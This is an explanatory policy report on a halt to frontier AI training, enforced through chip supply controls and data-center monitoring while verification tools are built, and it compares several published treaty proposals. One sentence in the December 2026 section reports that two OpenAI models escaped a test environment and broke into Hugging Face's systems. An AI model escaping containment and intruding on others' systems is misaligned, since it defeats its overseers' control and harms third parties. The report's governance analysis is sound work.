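# Using an AI moratorium to build the verification regime that ends it

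## What it means to halt first and build verification during the halt

A training halt, or moratorium, is an agreed ban on AI training runs above a set size. Some AI governance proposals treat it as the first stage of a longer agreement. Governments would enforce the halt with existing controls, mainly limits on AI chip supply and monitoring of large data centers. During the halt, they would build the chip records, inspections and technical checks needed for a more precise agreement. Once those worked, training would resume under rules.

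The order of the steps comes from a problem of trust. A government that stops training loses ground to any rival that continues in secret, so states are unlikely to accept a rule on AI training that they cannot check. Most of the tools for checking compliance are unfinished. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussion, Leicht and Singer (2026) call verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but they describe the science as "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from conversations with experts, that a firm that slows down alone risks losing its position to less cautious competitors.

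*Halting first* means that governments impose a crude ban on frontier training now and replace it with a more precise regime when verification tools are ready. Frontier training refers to runs at or near the largest scale so far, which produce the most capable models. If governments waited for the tools before acting, these runs would continue in the meantime.

Other plans build the tools before the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, which they may later use for a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. That Halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. A halt that ends when verification works has a more modest aim, because verification can establish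 whether a country is following the agreed rules on training, but not whether those rules make the training safe. A government could therefore want a longer halt even after every inspection tool was finished.

### Chips, training runs and thresholds

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips. Analysts usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. "Compute" means this processing work or the hardware that does it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts commonly count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Nvidia's later B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

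Large training runs need thousands of chips working together in a data center. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 H100s. Each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site of that size needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

In training, chips adjust a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model, called inference, uses those parameters to respond to users without changing them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11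 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed can do in a fifth of a second. About 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run, and the same chips can do both jobs. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a chip count or an electricity bill alone which of the two a busy data center is doing.

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement or law bans or monitors an activity. For instance, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size takes less time if the developer has more chips. The figures below assume the chips average 40 percent of their top speed.

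| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building, heavy cooling and its own grid connection, but a thousand chips could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Chips not declared to inspectors are hidden capacity, and the amount that matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, a thousand hidden chips cross it in a month. A stricter threshold therefore covers more of the dangerous training on paper, but it also requires inspectors to find smaller sites, so they reach the limits of detection sooner.

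### Why a halt is easier to check than a limit

An agreement might allow frontier training on conditions, for example that a company pass safety tests before training a larger model, or that it raise its training compute by no more than a fixed factor each year. Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips in a data center were computing, for how long, and whether that work fell within the rules. This is called workload verification, and it is hard partly because data center owners have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their code, their models and their customers' data. Inspectors would also need to know what to measure, and Leicht and Singer point out that even companies in favor of slower development have not settled whether a standard should refer to the capabilities of models, the allocation of compute, or the division of resources between serving current models and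 developing new ones.

A halt removes most of these questions. All large training runs are illegal, so nobody has to judge a run's purpose, its safety tests or whether it fits within a quota. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips working together on a training run has found a violation.

The history of nuclear testing offers a similar contrast between a limit and a ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons. To check compliance, they had to estimate the size of explosions from distant seismic readings, and the estimates were so rough that for years Washington accused Moscow of breaking the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better measurements, including some at the test sites. Under a total ban, any confirmed nuclear explosion would have been a violation, whatever its size.

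The comparison is imperfect because a training halt also has a threshold, but a halt leaves more room for error. Suppose it bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the runs governments most fear are a hundred times larger. An inspector whose estimate is off by a factor of three, or even ten, would still correctly conclude that those runs break the ban. If the limit were set close to the frontier, so that companies could use as much of their hardware as the rules allow, the same error could clear a violator or accuse a compliant company.

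Verifying a halt is harder if people keep using existing models, because data centers stay busy and inspectors must still distinguish training from running. Modern training methods make this difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the scored results, so much of the training compute goes into running the model. A halt would be easiest to verify if the chips were switched off, but that would greatly harm everyone who relies on them. A halt that leaves them on needs at least a rough form of workload verification from the first day, which reduces its advantage over a limit.

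### The two clocks

Two lengths of time decide whether the plan can work. *Hold time* is how long the interim controls, the simple measures that hold the halt from the start, can prevent banned training. *Build time* is how long it takes to finish, test and install the verification regime: the full system of chip tracking (a record of where each AI chip is, from factory to data center), inspection and workload verification. Both clocks start on the day the halt begins, and the plan works only if

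build time < hold time.

Hold time is finite for three reasons. Hidden capacity can grow through smuggling or secret production. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold gives less protection each year. Political support can also run out before any technical control fails. Build time depends on engineering, but negotiators also have to agree on access for inspectors, and factories may have to make governable hardware, meaning chips or add-on devices whose location or use outsiders can check or limit. A government that prefers the halt to the regime, or wants neither, can slow-walk the work, deliberately delaying it while appearing to cooperate.

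If hold time runs out first, governments must either let training resume without a way to check it or prolong a ban they can no longer enforce. Under an unenforceable ban, a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too, and may do so even if the rival is complying.

Nobody will know the build time or the hold time when the halt begins, and a plan that looks safe on average can still fail often. Suppose, for illustration, that build time is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five years and hold time anywhere from two to six, and that the two are independent. The averages are three and four years, which leaves a year to spare, but the regime would still be finished too late in about 28 percent of cases.

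Treating hold time and build time as independent is a simplification. If officials complete a chip registry in the first year, hidden chips become easier to find, which lengthens hold time while the rest of the regime is still being built. A ban on making new AI chips would also lengthen hold time, but it could lengthen build time too if verification depends on hardware that no factory has yet produced.

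The most direct way to improve the odds is to start building before the halt. If the regime needs five years of work and governments do two of them beforehand, three remain when the halt begins. Preparation therefore matters almost as much to a plan that halts first as to one that builds the tools first. In 2026, preparation had far more support than a halt did.

### The situation in December 2026

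No training halt is in force. The closest that people who build frontier models have come to a common position is "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement from July 28, 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They worried that AI systems would soon do much of AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

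The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. By mid-September there were close to 1,400 signatures. Signatories' own views could go further than the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, and that building the infrastructure for either was prudent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt frontier training, complained that the statement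 played down the danger.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and then went further, though still not as far as a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities and said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
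- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He also explained that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Plans to halt first would use the time to build verification as well.

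In November, Amodei (2026) again opposed a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A halt that both Washington and Beijing could verify would weaken the first reason considerably, because neither could use the halt to overtake the other. It would not affect the other two reasons. Amodei proposed legislation instead, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors.

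China's foreign ministry at first dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and think the position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a guess, but the diplomatic record of the following weeks at least shows a willingness to talk.

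During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a hotline could help contain a crisis, but it doesn't let either government see inside the other's data centers.

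Domestic American AI policy rests on voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are to set up: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. None of these layers caps the size of a training run, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord's vague mention of future laws as leaving room for tougher federal rules. The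 independent audits could still be of some use in a later halt by getting companies used to outsiders examining their work, but the auditors answer to no foreign government.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their dispute over American restrictions on advanced AI chips remained unresolved, with another meeting expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That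 dispute matters more to a halt than the warmth of the meeting, because chip supply is one of the two main controls that would keep a halt in place in its first months. Washington now uses that control to stay ahead of Beijing, but for a halt the two governments would have to operate it together.

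## Published plans that join a halt to building verification

None of the best-known plans for a training halt makes finished verification the condition for ending it. All of them rely on inspectors or chip records, and some would have engineers develop better tools during the halt, but training would resume, if at all, only after progress on safety. A halt that ends when verification works therefore combines parts of several proposals, which differ on what they would halt, how they would enforce the halt at first, what people would build during it, and what would end it.

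### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do so safely, which may take decades.

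The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Before starting one, developers would have to hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the compute, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

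This ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms could make smaller runs more capable. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today.

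The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Such bans are harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside former AI companies, and protection for whistleblowers, but they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how inspectors could check a research ban but does not settle which research the ban should cover.

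At first, the halt would depend on controlling chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to house every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Even with fast low-precision arithmetic, that many chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, while small clusters would move into monitored buildings. Members would track new AI chips from the factory onward and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. If a country kept violating the ban, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes against its AI hardware.

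An appendix sets out the order in which authorities would register existing clusters, with the largest first.

| Clusters larger than (H100-equivalents) | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each registration deadline roughly matches the time that clusters near the bottom of its size band would need to finish a banned run. A cluster of 110 chips, for example, would need about 106 days and must register by day 100. A cluster of 900 chips has the same deadline but could finish a banned run in 13 days. By day 100 it could have used almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took.

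The appendix also conflicts with the treaty text, allowing two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips where Article V gives every covered cluster 120 days. Two years looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. They still expect most of the world's chips to come under monitoring quickly, because relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of them.

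A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and, with support from member governments, lead research into better verification. Verification would start with on-site inspectors and move toward tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow remote monitoring and more kinds of permitted use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that hold up against states that try to cheat but fear getting caught.

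The draft makes verification a condition for lifting a ban in two places. A factory whose chips nobody can track must stop making them until the technical body accepts its tracking, and chips whose use inspectors cannot verify must stay off. The body may also authorize training runs above 10^24 FLOP, under its oversight, for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Better verification tools would make those exceptions easier to grant, so some large-scale training could resume while the general ban remained in force.

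The general ban would last much longer. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles contain no test for ending it. In the accompanying text, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions:

- a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
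- a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring

Good verification would help with the controls and the monitored project but not with alignment, so even perfect inspection could not satisfy everything on the list.

Any change to the treaty would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, which are at first the only members of its Executive Council. One objection is that this leaves the halt without an exit plan. Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows how to write a good test for safe superintelligence, and that a council can weigh the evidence as it appears. However, the consensus rule would let either government prolong the halt just by withholding its consent. A country could withdraw on its own only after giving twelve months' notice and removing or disabling its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

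### Two plans with higher ceilings

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. The 20 years is not an expiry date for these controls. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing. The plan turns to the science of building much more powerful AI that stays under human control only in Phase 2.

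*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists the plan's limits as a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP and a cap on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP a second, which is about 10,000 H100s. At full speed, that many H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap would constrain a single cluster long before the cap on total compute did. Developers would need licenses for smaller runs. Inspectors, a chip registry and remote shutdown would help enforce the limits. The plan would mainly build institutions, and Koopmanschap and Barten list no on-chip verification in it.

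*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised March 2025) would prohibit both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks. It would limit the computation used to run models as well as to train them. Koopmanschap and Barten give the caps as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running, the latter equal to about 100,000 H100s. Authorities would approve large runs in advance and could shut chips down remotely.

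Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes attested training, which produces a cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to make a model. This would be especially useful after a halt, when a developer would have to show that a permitted run matched what it had declared. Attested training would not reveal a run on undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no measure in the plan for locating such chips. That gap matters less under the plan's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP than it would under MIRI's lower one, because a run of that size needs a very large site.

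*Keep the Future Human* sets no end date for its limits. It leaves open the option of going beyond them, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue, so finished verification alone would not be enough to lift them.

### A pause button built in advance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, proposing that governments build the controls before any halt. They would first create a "Compute Pause Button", a system of hardware limits, chip tracking and legal controls, and could then use it to stop training above a set amount of compute. The team worked through AI Safety Camp, a research program, and included a member of the campaign group PauseAI.

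Some of the hardware could be ready much sooner than the rest. Under offline licensing, a chip can perform a set amount of computation, then stops or slows down severely unless an authority issues a new license. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could introduce this through firmware within a year, although a well-funded owner might break it. Limits on the connections between chips could also arrive within a year. Sealed modules that monitor everything a chip does would resist tampering far better, but they need several years of research. Estimates for model locking, which encrypts a finished model so that nobody can release it without approval, range from one to five years, and some forms also need several years of research.

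Chipmakers would have to build these devices, and governments would have to require them. A new oversight body, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would keep the registries and coordinate inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the pause temporary, but they don't specify its length or a condition for ending it. They suggest that an expert panel revise the compute threshold regularly, and sooner if a new model reaches the same performance with less compute.

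### How the thresholds compare

Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in only four of the eight proposals. The others, including the Oxford and RAND verification studies, focus on methods. The table gives approximate H100 counts for limits stated in FLOP per second.

| Plan | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed cap | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
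| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None set | None set | None set | None set |

The last row differs from the published comparison, which lists Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban above 10^25 FLOP. They mention that number only as an example of a threshold often cited in regulatory proposals, where it triggers closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. The figures for the MIRI draft match its text.

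The compute limits in the remaining bans differ by a factor of a thousand. By public estimates, no training run had passed 10^27 FLOP by mid-2025, so a ban at that level would have stopped training runs from growing further without reversing any past growth. MIRI's limit would have made many ordinary commercial runs illegal. Of the three plans with numerical limits, only the MIRI draft is therefore a halt in the strict sense, and the other two are closer to a ceiling.

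The higher limit is easier to enforce. At 40 percent of top speed, even 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while a thousand can reach 10^24 in a month. But the higher limit allows more capable models from the start, and better algorithms would erode both limits. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over six years MIRI's limit would permit the capabilities that the higher limit permits today.

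### What would count as the end

Exit conditions have had much less attention than the bans. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the treaty completely. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

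Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have signed an agreement with a compute limit like MIRI's, and grades possible conditions for relaxing it. A good condition should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risks have fallen. It should also be easy to verify, leave governments enough sovereignty, and have some precedent. A fixed time limit is simple to verify but inaccurate, and companies could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but experts and governments might disagree on whether it has happened.

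The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's plan would give other countries more time to react.

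Finke's proposal resembles a halt that buys time for verification, except that the work left to finish is the test for lifting the restrictions. Finke compares it with the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments committed to study ozone depletion before they agreed on cuts. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so the restrictions should come first and the conditions for lifting them later.

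Finke grades conditions for ending a halt, but finished verification is not among them. By the same criteria, it would probably do well on verifiability, because engineers can test whether a tool detects a hidden training run. It would do badly on accuracy, because it is not evidence that the risks have fallen. Governments that adopted it would have to address safety through the rules for resumed training. That is defensible for those who mainly fear losing a race to a rival. MIRI's researchers think premature superintelligence could kill everyone, so for them this condition would end the halt far too early.

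### Halting first or building first

Several plans call for governments to prepare for a halt without starting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and Al Ramiah and colleagues both propose this, while the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for work on the tools. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the goal as keeping major governments able to restrict frontier development if they come to see it as unacceptably risky. The paper uses MIRI's thresholds as its example of what those governments should be able to enforce.

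The main argument for halting first is that verification gets harder while training continues. As long as the most capable model is harmless to run, inspectors mostly need to know whether someone is training a new one. Once a model can do catastrophic damage or automate AI research, they must also know what people are using it for. Scher and colleagues expect that to require much more invasive controls. They judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, many people at the leading companies worried about automated AI research, so this reason for stopping early may already be weaker.

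Continued research can also make a verification tool obsolete before anyone installs it. One proposal would connect chips with cables fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers have since trained models across sites to comparable performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. A halt that restricts such research would give engineers more stable requirements to design for. If it also limited chip production, it would keep companies from spreading many more chips around the world in the meantime.

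A halt would also make verification more urgent. Governments have little reason to rush a tool for an agreement that may never exist, but under a halt they would lose something with each month of delay. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines within about a year instead of the usual five to ten. Manufacturers started production before the trials were finished, and regulators worked alongside them. Verification could go faster in the same way, for example if factories prepared to make monitoring devices while inspectors were still testing them. But almost everyone wanted a vaccine, while some governments under a halt might be content to see the verification tools arrive late.

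Those who would build verification before a halt start by asking why any country would sign. Scher and colleagues themselves expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models two countries that choose whether to join a pause and can secretly break it. In the model, a pause can last only if each country gains at least as much from it as it would have to spend on monitoring good enough to discourage cheating. If crude monitoring is very expensive, or cannot discourage cheating at any price, the country with less to gain stays out.

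Governments left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban because those tests were hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, banned a whole class of weapons with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and kept a large secret program, which Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Soviet collapse. The treaty restrained the countries that complied but gave them little protection from one that did not. An unverified training halt could do the same, and a country that cheated might gain a lead that the others could not close.

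The biological example is most worrying for small clusters because, like a secret weapons laboratory, they can fit in an ordinary building. Whether governments can halt before the tools are ready depends a good deal on where they set the threshold. They might accept a ban at 10^27 FLOP relying on the intelligence gathering they already have, but refuse one at 10^24 until inspectors could find much smaller sites. But starting with a high threshold would let companies keep training close to the frontier, where the danger of an unexpected jump in capability is greatest.

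Gan's model also qualifies the claim that a halt stops the target from moving. If the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible only through month 18.9. This figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but it is shorter than the two to five years Scher and colleagues cite for robust on-chip mechanisms. With those timings, a halt would fail unless engineers had done part of the work before it began or governments had stopped the growth in compute.

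Halting first is also somewhat less risky for the leading country in the model, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it catches up. If the leader pauses, the follower slows down, and a lead of, say, seven months lasts longer than seven months. This gives Washington some time to discover that Beijing is cheating, but only if its monitoring can detect it.

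Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, but their own staged path to the treaty begins with preparation, so the two orders differ less in practice than they appear to. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and begin research on verification. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and notify each other before major training runs. Next they would test methods for checking chip use while negotiating the ban. The halt would take effect only after that. Scher and colleagues present this path as hypothetical and do not recommend it over faster action.

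Such a sequence assumes that political support grows in steps, but it may also arrive suddenly, after an accident or a frightening new capability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and notes that the specialized supply chain for compute gives governments leverage. They could use it at short notice only if they already knew where the chips were. Under MIRI's rollout, which also depends on this, national authorities should already be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the first day, with buildings ready for relocated chips and staff trained to guard them.

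## Holding the halt with chip supply controls and data-center monitoring

On the first day of a halt, governments would have to deal with the chips still coming out of factories, the chips in data centers they know about, and the chips they have lost track of. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement the same way, so that an agreement holds if all new chips go to monitored sites, all monitored chips stay within the rules, and inspectors find any remaining chips. They judge known methods technically sufficient for new and monitored chips, because in the worst case governments could stop the factories and cut the power. They have no equivalent fallback for chips that nobody can locate. Their assessment doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles or how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

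### New chips

New chips need attention first because there are so many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide when the year began. At that pace, inspectors would later have to find nearly 2 million more H100-equivalents, from Nvidia alone, for every month without a working record of new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months.

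Very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the logic and feeds it data. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially controlling the world's capacity for the leading method. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic at about 90 percent, and think only two or three factories can run the process used for most AI chips.

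Stopping production of advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory would fall almost entirely on AI. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both by value in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, so stopping all production of that would mostly hit phones and other products. Blocking sales of lithography machines works more slowly, since existing factories keep running with the machines they have, but it prevents anyone from building a new supply chain hidden from inspectors.

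Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the making of its memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data center. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its country leaves the agreement.

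Arms inspectors have watched factories before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. Chips are harder to recognize from outside than missiles, but an inspector who can examine one can identify an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Where tracking isn't ready, the draft would have the factory stop. (Whether to cap output even where tracking works is a separate choice.)

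These controls would keep hidden capacity from growing, but they would not affect chips sold before the halt, and a determined buyer might still divert some chips in transit. They also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Taiwan is harder to include because Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its reactors through a three-way agreement with the United States.

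### China's own production

Halting AI chip production at TSMC or Samsung would not halt it in Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. China's total is higher because Cambricon, Alibaba and others are increasing production of their own chips.

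Foreign suppliers still have some influence over that number. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Memory is the tighter limit for now. About 510,000 of this year's Ascend chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type that Chinese firms can supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

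For a halt, Huawei's output should be compared with the compute threshold rather than with Nvidia's output, which is the comparison that matters in a race. Suppose 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output went missing. Those 8,800 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of top speed, could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days and 10^25 FLOP in about a month. In practice they would probably be slower. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers now have a strong reason to make the chips work, because American export controls leave them few alternatives.

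A halt would therefore need inspectors inside SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and China's packaging plants. Foreign governments can reduce Chinese production by withholding machines and memory, but they cannot count the chips from abroad. The main obstacle is getting China's consent, because it built up this industry to be free of American control and would now have to let American inspectors record what it makes. Finding the factories is not the problem, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

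### What leaks through existing controls

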